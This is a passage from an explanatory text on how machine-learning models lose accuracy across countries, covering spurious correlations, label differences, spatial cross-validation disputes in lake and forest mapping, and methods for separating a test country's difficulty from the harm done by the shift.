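There is some experimental evidence that changing the inputs harms what a model learns more than changing the class frequencies does. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) altered the training data in each way separately and scored the models on a fixed test set. Changing the class shares lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding moderate noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points, and adding more noise caused severe, erratic failures. Because the test set never changed, the first sum in the formula above was zero by design, so the experiment doesn't show that a new class mix in the test country is harmless. Random noise is also a poor substitute for the ways kitchens differ between countries.

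### Patterns that hold only in the training country

Suppose the task is to tell kettles from toasters, and the German data contain equal numbers of each. White tiles appear behind 90% of the kettles and 10% of the toasters. A classifier that answers "kettle" when there are tiles and "toaster" otherwise will be right 90% of the time. In a country where tiles appear behind 30% of kettles and 70% of toasters, the same rule is right 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

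The classifier has learned a spurious correlation between tiles and kettles, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere. Using the tiles also raises the validation score, because they help there too. The classifier gets all of the validation pictures with a misleading wall wrong, but these make up only 10% of the set, and the team would have to suspect the tiles before it thought to score them separately. In pictures from abroad, a sign of the problem is that the classifier still recognises kettles in front of tiles but misses the others.

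Kamalu and Choi (2020), in *Road Mapping in Low Data Environments with OpenStreetMap*, trained models to sort roads in satellite pictures of Kenya and Peru into major roads, minor roads and two-track paths. A model trained and tested in Kenya was 80% accurate, and one trained with the road itself blacked out was still 79% accurate. Evidently the surroundings indicate the type of road, and these vary between countries. Models trained in Kenya were only 46% accurate in Peru, and models trained in Peru were 60% accurate in Kenya. Guessing would be 33% accurate.

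The foreign test sets had equal numbers of each type of road, so an unusual mix of roads can't explain these low scores. The surroundings may explain them, but the blackout experiment doesn't establish this. It shows that a model can succeed by using the surroundings, but not that the ordinary model did, and the black strip still shows the route of the road. A more direct test would be to check whether the model shown only the road, which scored 77% in Kenya, loses less accuracy in Peru.

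Phone data also contains cues that work better in some countries than in others. In *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing*, Assi, Kun and colleagues (2023) tried to recognise what students were doing from their phone data. Use of health and fitness apps was among the best signs that a student was doing sport in the UK, Italy and Denmark, but a much weaker sign in Mongolia and Paraguay, where students used such apps less. Without data from the test users, every model had an AUC below 0.70 in countries it wasn't trained on.

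A model can also pick up cues from how an institution works. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) analyses models that detect which site a record came from and use that site's usual rate of disease in their predictions. If a hospital that used to test only high-risk patients begins to test everyone, those predictions become wrong, even if the disease looks the same. The analysis concerns sites in the training data, but a foreign hospital whose scans happen to resemble those of a high-risk German clinic could presumably mislead a model in the same way.

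### Photographs from the United States and Asia

Unfamiliar objects and misleading backgrounds both lower recall, so they are hard to tell apart. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, tried to do it with photographs from Flickr. They treated each picture as an object $f$ and a background $b$, assumed that the two are independent once the label is known, and wrote

$$P(x,y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(f \mid y)\,P(y).$$

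Context shift is a change in an object's surroundings, design shift is a change in the object's design, and prior shift is a change in class frequencies. The assumption that these three factors are independent is doubtful, since a charcoal stove is more likely than an electric one to stand outdoors, but the factors are useful for sorting examples.

Kalluri and colleagues trained the same kind of network, ResNet-50, on American and on Asian pictures. The scores are the percentage of pictures for which the network's first answer was correct:

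| Task | Trained on | Tested on USA | Tested on Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 kinds of scene | USA | 56.4 | 36.3 |
| 205 kinds of scene | Asia | 21.0 | 49.6 |
| 600 kinds of object | USA | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| 600 kinds of object | Asia | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The American scene model did worse still on 8,358 pictures from Africa, at 32.2%.

The researchers made a balanced version of each dataset, with 200 to 300 pictures per category, to remove the effect of class frequencies. The drop in accuracy from the United States to Asia shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 percentage points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. They conclude that context and design still account for a substantial drop. That seems right, because when class frequencies are the same in both places, accuracy can fall only if recall falls.

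Class frequencies did not necessarily cause the other 7.2 and 4.0 points, because balancing also removed about a quarter of the categories and left fewer pictures of the common ones. For scenes, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy in Asia rose from 36.3% to 42.6%, as one would expect if the class mix had been part of the problem. For objects, accuracy in Asia barely moved, and the gap narrowed because accuracy in the United States fell by 3.6 points.

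The separate evidence for context and for design is more anecdotal. Kalluri and colleagues grouped the objects and found that accuracy dropped least for food, such as ice cream and bottled water, which looks much the same everywhere. Accuracy dropped significantly for animals, even though they also look the same, and the researchers attribute this to differences in climate and habitat. It also dropped notably for household equipment such as candles and brooms, which they attribute to design. Heat maps of the regions that influenced an answer support both explanations in individual pictures. In one, the network focused on the background and labeled a kitchen an art studio. In another, it located an oil lamp correctly but labeled it a bouquet. These are selected examples, and nobody tested whether swapping the backgrounds changed the answers.

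An earlier version of *GeoNet*'s object dataset had 700 categories, and Kalluri and colleagues removed 100 with ambiguous meanings, such as "fancy dress" and "prey". The American model's accuracy then rose by 9.7 points in the United States and 7.3 in Asia, so the gap grew slightly. Ambiguous categories therefore did not cause the gap, though annotators could still disagree about categories whose names seem clear.

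More training data helped, but not enough. Kalluri and colleagues took larger networks, already trained on hundreds of millions or even billions of web pictures, and trained them further on American pictures. These networks still did worse in Asia than the same networks further trained on Asian pictures. Newer models also perform unevenly across regions. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked general-purpose models that take both pictures and text to work out where a photograph was taken, and found scores up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. On a similar task that also asks about time, *TimeSpot* (2026) reports accuracies from near zero to perfect within a single Asian country, depending on the model. It attributes the unevenness to the amount of training data from each country. That is plausible, but these tests can't confirm it because they don't control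 what the models were trained on. They also test recognising places, which is a different task from recognising objects.

### Labels that mean something different

If annotators in the test country follow different labelling rules, the classifier will make confident mistakes even on pictures that closely resemble its training data. The validation set can't reveal these mistakes, because the German annotators who labelled the training data also labelled the validation set. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* points out that a change in labelling rules may be the hardest shift to adapt to, since the relation between input and label is what the model has learned.

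When two countries label objects by different rules, the errors tend to fall between particular pairs of labels, and in one direction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the case where two classes merge into one. If Kenyan annotators call both cups and mugs "cup", a German classifier that labels every mug "mug" will be marked wrong each time, while its results for sofas stay the same. Mugs unlike those in the training data could produce the same table of errors. But if Kenyan annotators also label the mugs in the German photographs "cup", the two countries' labelling rules differ.

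For chest X-rays, *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) argues that researchers should worry more about labels than about images. Its models did well on over half of the diagnostic tasks when tested across datasets, but their results on the rest varied greatly. The paper reasons that a change in the images alone should have affected all the tasks. It suggests that radiologists from different schools of thought disagree about which findings to report. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a different scanner could easily obscure a faint nodule while leaving an enlarged heart easy to see.

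Collecting labels can also change them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three American datasets with one from a Spanish hospital. The Spanish labels come from translated reports, 27% of which were checked by hand. A model trained in Boston might lose accuracy in Spain because of the patients, the radiologists or the translation.

When direct checks are impossible, some researchers work by elimination. The credit-risk framework mentioned above first tests whether a changed composition explains the drop, then whether changed inputs do. The rest is attributed to the model itself and interpreted as a change in the relation between input and outcome, though it also includes anything the first two steps missed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers formal tests for a similar division.

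### Alone or not alone in five countries

All four causes could have affected the results of a study of students' phone data. *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez, 2024) used data from 581 students at universities in five countries. For four weeks in late 2020, an app asked the students every hour whether they were alone and recorded data such as their steps, app use and nearby wireless networks. After excluding students with too few reports, the researchers trained one model per country to infer from ten minutes of phone data whether a student was alone. The scores below are AUCs, and those on the diagonal are for new students in the training country.

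| Trained in | UK | Denmark | Italy | Paraguay | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.671 | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.538 |
| Denmark | 0.519 | 0.678 | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.522 |
| Italy | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.576 |
| Paraguay | 0.580 | 0.501 | 0.561 | 0.754 | 0.574 |
| Mongolia | 0.555 | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.628 | 0.755 |

The models average 0.71 in the country they were trained in and 0.56 in other countries. Only 17 Danish and 24 Paraguayan students had enough data, so small differences between countries mean little, but every model did worse in every foreign country than in its training country.

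Students in the UK were alone in 69% of their reports, compared with 25% for students in Mongolia. A model that always predicted "alone" would have had an accuracy of 69% in the UK and 25% in Mongolia. AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is, so this difference can't explain the drop in the table. The makeup of the "not alone" class also differs between countries. Mongolian students were with their families in more than 60% of their reports, while British and Danish students spent more of their time with partners. An evening with parents probably leaves different traces on a phone from an evening with a partner, and a change like this within a class can affect AUC.

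The model trained in Mongolia and tested in the UK must also have had a badly placed cut-off between the two answers for British students. It ranked them slightly better than chance (AUC 0.555), but its F1-score was 0.31, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Mongolia's low share of "alone" reports does not obviously explain this, because Mäder and colleagues had artificially balanced the two classes in training.

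Unfamiliar inputs may well explain the loss of accuracy in Mongolia, where 60% of the sensor data were missing and the researchers filled in estimates. Another possibility is that models learn cues specific to one country. In Italy, the features most clearly linked to being with other people were travelling in a vehicle and walking, whereas in Mongolia they were mostly the kinds of app that students used. A model trained on four countries together came within about 3 percentage points of the local model's AUC in the UK and Denmark, but fell 12.7 points short in Mongolia.

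Mäder and colleagues say that the Mongolian results could come from differences in the sensor data or in social context, and their study can't separate the two. Students may also differ in what they mean by "alone". A student in her bedroom, with her parents in the next room, could reasonably say she is alone or that she isn't, and customs about this may vary. Asking students in Ulaanbaatar and Aalborg to classify the same twenty situations would at least show whether they use the word in the same way.

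## Random splits, nearby samples and the dispute over spatial validation

Even if the German team keeps all the photographs of one kitchen on the same side of the split, its validation score can overstate the classifier's accuracy in the rest of Germany. Suppose a housing company fitted the same kitchen in every flat of a large block. A random split by home puts some of those flats in the training set and others in the validation set, so the classifier is validated on kitchens almost identical to ones it was trained on. A customer's kitchen in another town would have no such close match in the training set.

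This is an effect of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby things to be more alike than things far apart. Hutchinson Lab's *How to Evaluate ML Models in Geospatial Settings?* gives the example of rainfall, which is more similar in neighbouring cities than in distant ones. Researchers who map forests, soils and lakes have argued for years about how a split should deal with it.

### Twelve measurements from four lakes

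Suppose an agency measures chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, three times in each of four lakes. The results, in milligrams per cubic metre, are 4, 5 and 6 in lake A; 14, 15 and 16 in lake B; 24, 25 and 26 in lake C; and 34, 35 and 36 in lake D. It wants a model that predicts chlorophyll from satellite pictures, and it scores candidates by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2},$$

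where $y_i$ is a measurement, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average measurement. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For these twelve measurements the denominator is 1,508.

The first candidate has learned nothing about algae. It finds the training lake with the most similar shoreline and predicts the average of that lake's training measurements. If the agency holds out one measurement at a time, the other two from the same lake stay in the training set. For the lake with measurements of 4, 5 and 6, the model predicts 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Its squared errors total 4.5 per lake and 18 overall, so its $R^2$ is 0.99.

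If the agency holds out a whole lake at a time, the model has to predict that lake's values from a different lake. Suppose A's shoreline looks most like C's, and B's most like D's. The model then predicts 25 for A, 35 for B, 5 for C and 15 for D. The squared errors add up to 4,808, and $R^2$ falls to −2.19.

The second model predicts chlorophyll from how green the water is, and it is always off by 5, whichever lakes it was trained on. Its $R^2$ is 0.80 under both splits. So the random split inflates the first model's score and also leads the agency to choose the model that would be useless in a fifth lake. But if the agency only wants to predict next week's chlorophyll in the same four lakes, the first model is better.

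Real lake data have the same structure. In the data behind *Evolutionary Architecture Search for Chlorophyll-a Prediction in Lakes using Sentinel-2* (2026), a single lake contributes up to 17 observations. The study splits the data by lake to stop models from memorising individual lakes, so its 350 test observations come from 129 lakes that supplied no training data.

### The GLORIA lake study

*Geographic Imbalance and Spatial Generalisation in Machine Learning for Global Water Quality* (Kumari, Alikas and Dev, 2026), a conference poster, compared four ways of splitting GLORIA, a collection of 6,675 water samples. The United States supplied 41.6% of the samples, and Africa and Asia supplied very few. The researchers trained XGBoost and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict three properties of the water.

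One split was random, with 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing. The others left out one climate zone, one region or one country at a time. These are the median $R^2$ values for the random and country splits, with ranges where the two models differed:

| Property of the water | Random split | Leave-one-country-out |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorophyll | at most 0.88 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Suspended solids | 0.68–0.70 | 0.42–0.46 |
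| Coloured dissolved matter | 0.61 | 0.13–0.14 |

Coloured dissolved matter is the brown stain that water picks up from soil and rotting plants. Under the country split, the middle half of its $R^2$ values ran from −1.05 to 0.40. At −1.05, a model's squared error is about twice that of always predicting the average of the test data.

Kumari and colleagues blame both leakage from nearby samples and unfamiliar water. GLORIA consists mostly of clear, blue lakes, so models trained on it have learned little about brown ones. Their comparison can't establish that this mismatch is the root cause, as they claim, because leaving out a country removes both the nearby samples and that country's kind of water. A fifth split, leaving out one lake at a time, would help separate the two causes, because it would remove the test lake's samples from the training data but keep similar lakes in the same country.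 A drop in $R^2$ from the random split to this one would be due mostly to leakage, and a further drop under the country split mostly to unfamiliar water.

Chlorophyll predictions held up far better, which is consistent with leakage. The random split gave all three properties nearby training samples, but those samples don't help equally with each property. The brown stain depends largely on the surrounding soils and probably changes slowly, so an earlier sample from the same lake is nearly enough to predict it. An earlier sample is less useful for chlorophyll because algae can bloom and die within weeks.

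Some of the drop may also come from how $R^2$ is calculated. Its denominator is the variance of the test values, and lakes in one country usually vary less than lakes worldwide. A model with a mean squared error of 4 everywhere would have an $R^2$ of 0.6 on a worldwide test set with a variance of 10, but only 0.2 in a country with a variance of 5. If Kumari and colleagues calculated $R^2$ separately for each country, as their medians suggest, it could have fallen without any increase in the errors. Comparing errors in the original units would show whether they increased.

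Kumari and colleagues also conclude that more diverse data would help more than a better model, because both models did about equally badly. But both are built from decision trees, which can't extrapolate a trend far beyond their training data, so their similar results are weak evidence about other kinds of model. A neural network in *Global Chlorophyll-a Retrieval algorithm from Sentinel 2 Using Residual Deep Learning* (2025), trained on lakes from many climates, reached an $R^2$ of 0.79 for chlorophyll on 867 independent water bodies. That fits the poster's advice, although those water bodies may be in countries that the training data already covered.

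### The central African forest study

The best-known case against random splits comes from forest mapping. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) wanted to explain why two widely used maps of the carbon in tropical forests showed opposite patterns in central Africa, although both had good validation scores.

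They imitated the method behind the maps, using inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. From these they estimated the biomass, the dry weight of living trees above ground, in squares one kilometre wide. A random forest then predicted biomass from climate, terrain, soil and satellite data. The researchers first assigned squares to ten folds at random. They then used spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas, and divided the squares into 44 geographic clusters. (The usual version, block cross-validation, holds out the blocks of a grid.)

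| Method | $R^2$ | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Geographic clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

Ploton and colleagues define $R^2$ as the squared correlation between predictions and observations, so theirs can't be negative.

They also tested single squares after deleting all the training data within a given radius of each one, a method called buffered leave-one-out. $R^2$ was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. The distance at which $R^2$ approached zero roughly matches the distance over which biomass was autocorrelated. They found the latter to be about 120 km using a variogram, a curve that shows how much pairs of squares differ as the distance between them grows.

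A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the full model. Ploton and colleagues could also predict a square's location from its climate, terrain and satellite data, with an error of about 25 km. Like the shoreline model in the lake example, the full model had apparently identified each location and reproduced values from nearby. Unfamiliar conditions probably don't explain the drop in performance with distance, because the buffered test used only squares whose conditions were within the range of the remaining training data.

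All the training and test data came from the same five countries, so the random split gave a misleading picture of unsampled forest even in those countries.

### The case against spatial cross-validation

The reply came a year later. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, begin from what the accuracy of a map means. If a map has $N$ cells, with true values $z_i$ and predictions $\hat{z}_i$, its root mean squared error is

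$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{z}_i - z_i)^2}.$$

The sum covers every cell, including those next to a training point. The map is often most accurate in those cells, so a test that excludes them will overstate the map's error.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a probability sample, in which researchers draw new points at random from the whole map and each cell has a known chance of being selected. Some of these points will be close to training points, but only as often as cells across the map are close to them. The resulting estimate of the map's accuracy is unbiased, however strong the autocorrelation.

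They tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, 928 km by 1,642 km, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest, and compared its real error over the whole area with the estimate from each validation method. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of drawing the points. Random cross-validation was almost unbiased when the training points were evenly or randomly spread, but underestimated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in all three cases, the buffered method severely.

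This is unsurprising given the distances. With 500 random points over that area, the average cell is about 28 km from the nearest point. The buffered method deleted all training data within 350 km of each test point, so it measured how well the model would do beyond that distance, and almost none of the map is that far from a sample point.

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to measure map accuracy. Their experiment supports this for evenly sampled maps, but it doesn't justify trusting the random validation score in Ploton and colleagues' study. Ploton's African forest plots lay in dense clusters with wide gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found random validation too optimistic for clustered data.

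Probability samples are also hard to get. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* would have benefited from national forest inventories, but the inventories' methods differ between countries and access is mostly restricted. Many researchers therefore keep using spatial splits. For example, *Managed rainforests support higher carbon density and sequestration in the Congo Basin* validated its biomass models on ten geographic clusters. Others report a score but warn about its reliability. *Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest has turned Africa's forests* gives an $R^2$ of 0.85 against airborne laser measurements, but cautions that this may be too optimistic because the test areas were close to the training data.

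### Matching the distances met in use

Random validation tests a model too close to its training data if the samples are clustered, and spatial validation often tests it too far away. Mila, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a method known as NNDM in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*. It aims to test the model at distances similar to those between the training data and the places where the model will be used.

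NNDM holds out one sample at a time and deletes just enough nearby training samples to make two sets of distances similar. The first set contains the distance from each place where the model will make predictions to the nearest training sample. The second contains the distance from each held-out sample to the nearest sample still in training.

This requires a separate model for each sample, which is slow. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the idea to a small number of folds. To measure the mismatch, they use the Wasserstein statistic,

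$$W = \int \left|\,G_{\text{val}}(r) - G_{\text{use}}(r)\,\right| dr,$$

where $G_{\text{val}}(r)$ is the share of held-out samples with a training sample within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ is the same share for the places where the model will be used. When the two sets have the same number of distances, $W$ has a simple meaning. Sort both sets from shortest to longest, pair them off, and average the differences.

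Suppose that a model will make predictions at four places, and that three possible splits each hold out four samples:

| | Distances to the nearest training sample (km) | $W$ (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Places where the model will be used | 5, 20, 40, 75 | – |
| Random folds | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 32 |
| Folds made of a few large areas | 60, 80, 90, 110 | 50 |
| Folds made of many small areas | 10, 20, 35, 70 | 3.75 |

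The random folds make the task too easy and the large areas make it too hard. The small areas come closest to real use. The method, kNNDM, finds such folds as follows:

1. It tests whether the samples are closer to one another than the places of use are to the samples. If they aren't, it uses random folds and stops.
2. Otherwise, it groups the samples into geographic clusters. It tries up to 100 different numbers of clusters, from one per fold to one per sample.
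3. For each number, it merges the clusters into the required number of folds, putting neighbouring clusters into different folds.
4. It calculates $W$ for each arrangement and keeps the one with the smallest value.

The researchers then train one model per fold as usual. Linnenbrink and colleagues advise pooling all the held-out predictions and calculating accuracy once, because the folds can differ in size. Pooling would also avoid the problem with country-level $R^2$ values described above.

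On simulated data for Spain and Portugal, kNNDM gave fairly reliable estimates whether the samples were regular, random or clustered, although they varied more when the clustering was strong. Estimates were generally more accurate when $W$ was smaller. With 4,000 strongly clustered samples, kNNDM took 1.2 minutes and NNDM took 4.8 days.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, returned to the Amazon experiment and added two cases, one with part of the area unsampled and one where the model predicted for an entirely new region. They argue that most real maps lie between filling small gaps and predicting for new regions, and that the split should depend on where a map lies in that range. kNNDM gave reliable estimates in every case except the new region. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop kNNDM,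 so an independent test would be useful.

In the new region, even kNNDM and spatial blocks overestimated the model's accuracy. They separated training and validation samples by distances much closer to those in real use than random folds did, but the region also had conditions absent from the training and validation data. The researchers suggest relying on the score only within the "area of applicability", where conditions differ from the training data no more than they did during validation. The estimates were more accurate there, but the rest of the map, which could be most of a new country, has no accuracy estimate.

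### Which split suits which use

Both sides of the dispute could accept a principle from Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*. The test data should resemble the new cases that the model will meet, and the training data should resemble the full dataset used to build the final model. When no probability sample is available, this suggests the following choices:

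| Where the model will be used | Split |
|---|---|
| Sites that already have samples | Random split of the samples |
| New sites in the sampled countries, with samples spread evenly | Random split of the sites |
| New sites in the sampled countries, with samples in clusters | Folds matched to the distances in use, as in kNNDM |
| Countries with no data | Whole countries held out |

A score of 0.61 for dissolved matter from a random split may therefore be about right for someone filling gaps between well-sampled American lakes, but not for someone planning to use the model in a country with no samples. Wadoux and colleagues' objection does not apply to the second user, because a country without data has no cells next to a training point. Their reasoning supports a test by country in this case, since the new country is the population this user is interested in.

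Holding out a country can still leave spatially autocorrelated samples in the training data, just across the border. For example, Germany, Austria and Switzerland share Lake Constance, so a leave-one-country-out test on Germany could include samples from the German shore while samples from the Swiss shore remain in training. This is a fair test if the model will be used in countries next to those with data. If the model will be used on another continent, the team should also delete training samples near the border.

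No split of the German photographs can reproduce the distance of about 6,000 km to Kenya, because Germany is less than 900 km from north to south. Linnenbrink and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that researchers can match folds on the model's inputs instead of distance. But that won't help with objects that no German home contains.

Splitting the training region's data spatially can still help in choosing between models. Hutchinson Lab trained five classifiers to predict whether a species of sparrow was present at sites in two Alaskan parks, then tested them in a third. Random cross-validation estimated a 32% error for a linear support vector machine, but its error in the new park was only 19%. For naive Bayes, the estimate was 35% and the actual error was 40%. So error estimates from the training region can also be too high for a new one. Random validation favoured a nearest-neighbour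 model, which got 33% wrong in the new park, whereas block and buffered validation both favoured the support vector machine, one of the two best models there. The test covered only one new park and 134 sites, so it doesn't show that spatial splits usually choose better models.

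## Separating the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test country

The support vector machine did better in the third Alaskan park than in cross-validation on the two training parks, probably because sparrows were easier to predict in the third park. Models also sometimes score lower abroad because the test country is harder to predict, not because their training data came from somewhere else.

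The validation score minus the test score does not measure the harm done by the shift, because the two scores come from different data. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers in some regions plant more densely. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart when they overlap, so a program that finds them in photographs will do worse in those regions even if its developers trained it there.

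A small difference in accuracy can also be misleading. Koh and colleagues trained a language model on Amazon reviews of books, films, electronics and kitchen goods to predict their star ratings. It was right for 75.4% of new reviews from those categories and 75.2% of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, which were absent from its training data. But a model trained on clothing reviews was right for 83.0% of them. Clothing reviews were easier to rate, which hid a loss of nearly 8 points from the change of category.

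### Choosing a baseline

To measure the harm, the German team needs an estimate of how well its classifier would do in Kenya if there were no shift. Write $A(G \to K)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on German photographs and tested on Kenyan ones. Koh and colleagues describe several baselines to compare it with, and these three are the most useful for countries:

| Comparison | Baseline | Labelled data needed from Kenya | Bias |
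|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | $A(G \to G)$ | A test set | Counts any difference in difficulty as harm |
| Test-to-test | $A(K \to K)$ | A test set, and a training set as large as the German one | Understates the harm if the Kenyan training set is smaller |
| Mixed-to-test | $A(G{+}K \to K)$ | A test set, and enough photographs to replace part of the German training set | Tends to understate the harm, because one model has to fit both countries |

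The train-to-train comparison is the usual one because it needs no extra training. It is fair when the training and test domains are drawn at random from one large pool. Koh and colleagues use it for wildlife photographs from 323 cameras. They divided the cameras at random, so neither group should be much harder than the other. The comparison can be unfair with a single training country, which may happen to be unusually easy or hard.

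A full matrix of countries separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test country. Each country serves as the home test for one model and as a foreign test for all the others, so differences in difficulty cancel out when the team compares the average home result with the average foreign result. In the study of whether students were alone, the models averaged an AUC of 0.71 at home and 0.56 abroad. Differences in difficulty can't explain that gap, although they might explain a gap between any two cells.

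The test-to-test comparison is the cleanest for a single country, but Koh and colleagues did not use it for any of the ten datasets in their benchmark, because the training sets contained most of the available data. If only 5,000 Kenyan photographs are available for training, the German team can make the comparison fair by cutting the German training set to 5,000. The result then applies to models trained on 5,000 photographs, and the harm from the shift may be different with 50,000.

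Koh and colleagues therefore prefer the mixed-to-test control where they can run it. They move half of the test set into the training set, remove about the same number of original training examples, and score both the old and the new model on the other half. This also shows whether one model can do well in both places. If it can't, a better method of training the same kind of model is unlikely to help.

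Training a model on several domains at once can lower its performance on those domains. Koh and colleagues found this when they predicted where a protein called JUND binds to DNA in different kinds of cell. Models trained on several kinds of cell together had an average precision (a measure of ranking on which 100 is perfect) of 54.1 on those kinds and 42.9 on a new kind. Models trained and tested on one kind at a time averaged 62.4. The harm from the new kind of cell is therefore about 11 points against the mixed baseline and 20 against the single-kind baseline. Neither figure is precise, because results varied a lot between training runs, but a mixed baseline could clearly hide much of the harm in a case like this.

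### A worked example

Suppose the German classifier scores 90% in Germany and 70% in Kenya. The team takes 10,000 German photographs out of its training set of 50,000, puts in 10,000 Kenyan ones, and trains a new model in the same way. The new model scores 78% on the same Kenyan test photographs. The gap of 20 points then splits in two:

$$\underbrace{90-70}_{\text{whole gap: }20} \;=\; \underbrace{(90-78)}_{\text{difficulty: }12} \;+\; \underbrace{(78-70)}_{\text{shift: }8}$$

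Even with local examples, the model scores 12 points lower in Kenya than the original did in Germany. Only 8 points of the original model's gap between the two countries come from the lack of Kenyan training data. If the team had attributed the whole gap to the shift, it would have greatly overestimated the benefit of collecting Kenyan photographs.

The subtraction is always valid, but calling its two parts "difficulty" and "shift" requires some assumptions.

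Both training sets must be the same size. If the team had added the Kenyan photographs without removing any German ones, some of the 8 points might have come from the larger training set of 60,000 examples. The team must also give both models the same architecture and amount of tuning.

The Kenyan share of the new training set must be large enough for the model to learn what is different about Kenya. Suppose a model trained on 50,000 Kenyan photographs would score 82%. Difficulty would then account for 8 points of the drop and the shift for 12, so the mixed control would have measured only two-thirds of the shift's effect. If there is enough data, the team can try several shares and see whether the score is still rising.

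The Kenyan training and test photographs need to come from different homes. Otherwise the new model scores higher partly by recognising particular kitchens, and the team mistakes this gain for harm from the shift. This error is in the opposite direction to the previous one, but the two won't necessarily cancel out.

The test set has to be large enough. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs, the new model alone is right on 12% of them, and the old model alone is right on 4%. The difference is 8 points, with a standard error of

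$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.04-0.08^2}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. With 100 photographs it would be 3.9 points, and the 8 points could easily be mostly luck.

Difficulty depends on the model as well as the country. Some of it comes from blurred pictures and careless labels, which would limit any model, and some from pictures that a larger network could handle. But a systematic difference in labelling counts as shift. If Kenyan annotators call mugs "cups", the new model learns to do the same and scores higher on those pictures than the old model can.

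Some of the results in earlier sections can be split in the same way. The network that Kalluri and colleagues trained on American scenes scored 56.4% in the United States and 36.3% in Asia, where the Asian network scored 49.6%. Of the 20.1-point gap, 6.8 points are difficulty and 13.3 are shift. For objects, the Asian network scored 60.4% in Asia, above the American network's 56.4% at home. Difficulty is therefore −4.0 points, and the harm from the shift is 23.4 points, larger than the 19.4-point gap. (This takes the two training sets as comparable in size and quality.)

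### Wheat, poverty, driving and police stops

Two of the datasets in Koh and colleagues' benchmark have a mixed-to-test control and a split by country. Predictions of household wealth from satellite pictures correlated at 0.45 with survey figures when the training data left out the test countries, and at 0.60 when it included some examples from them. Each correlation had a standard deviation of 0.06 across repeats. For wheat, a detector trained on European pictures scored 49.6% on pictures from other continents, while the mixed-to-test control scored 63.3%.

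These results are now mainly of historical interest. The wheat detector used a 2015 design, and Koh and colleagues trained it without data augmentation, the artificial variation of training pictures, which they say might have narrowed the gap. They also tuned both models for unseen domains, which slightly handicapped the control. The wheat figures are still useful because they come with a train-to-train score, 77.1% on new pictures from the European sessions. This makes it possible to split the gap for each photographic session:

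| Test pictures | European model | Mixed control | Difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 49.6 | 63.3 | 13.8 | 13.7 |
| Usask_1, Canada | 77.1 | 78.3 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| KSU_3, United States | 48.9 | 73.3 | 3.8 | 24.4 |
| Terraref_2, United States | 16.0 | 34.7 | 42.4 | 18.7 |

About half of the overall gap comes from the difficulty of the test images. The European model did far worse on Terraref_2 than on KSU_3, the other American session, but the shift reduced its performance more on KSU_3, where training on local pictures would nearly close the gap. Even the control found little wheat on Terraref_2, where the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat.

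The shift column probably overstates the effect of changing country. Koh and colleagues split the pictures in each session at random, so the control had trained on pictures from the same sessions it was tested on. Part of the 13.7 points may therefore come from training on the same field and camera. Holding out whole sessions would measure how well a model with some American or Australian training data does on a new field in the same country.

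Such gaps also don't measure how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially. That selection was reasonable for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it means that the average of the benchmark's gaps will probably overestimate the drop in a new country.

They also describe some of the datasets they left out. In one, a model answered nine yes-or-no questions about pictures taken from cars, such as whether there was a bus or a pedestrian. Trained on 53,277 pictures from New York, it scored 87.9% on new pictures from New York and 86.9% on pictures from California. The shift seems to have done little harm, though this was a train-to-train comparison, so easier pictures in California could have hidden some of the harm. This is a real possibility with these data, because in a similar test by time of day, a model scored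 87.1% on a mixture of day and night pictures and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daylight hours.

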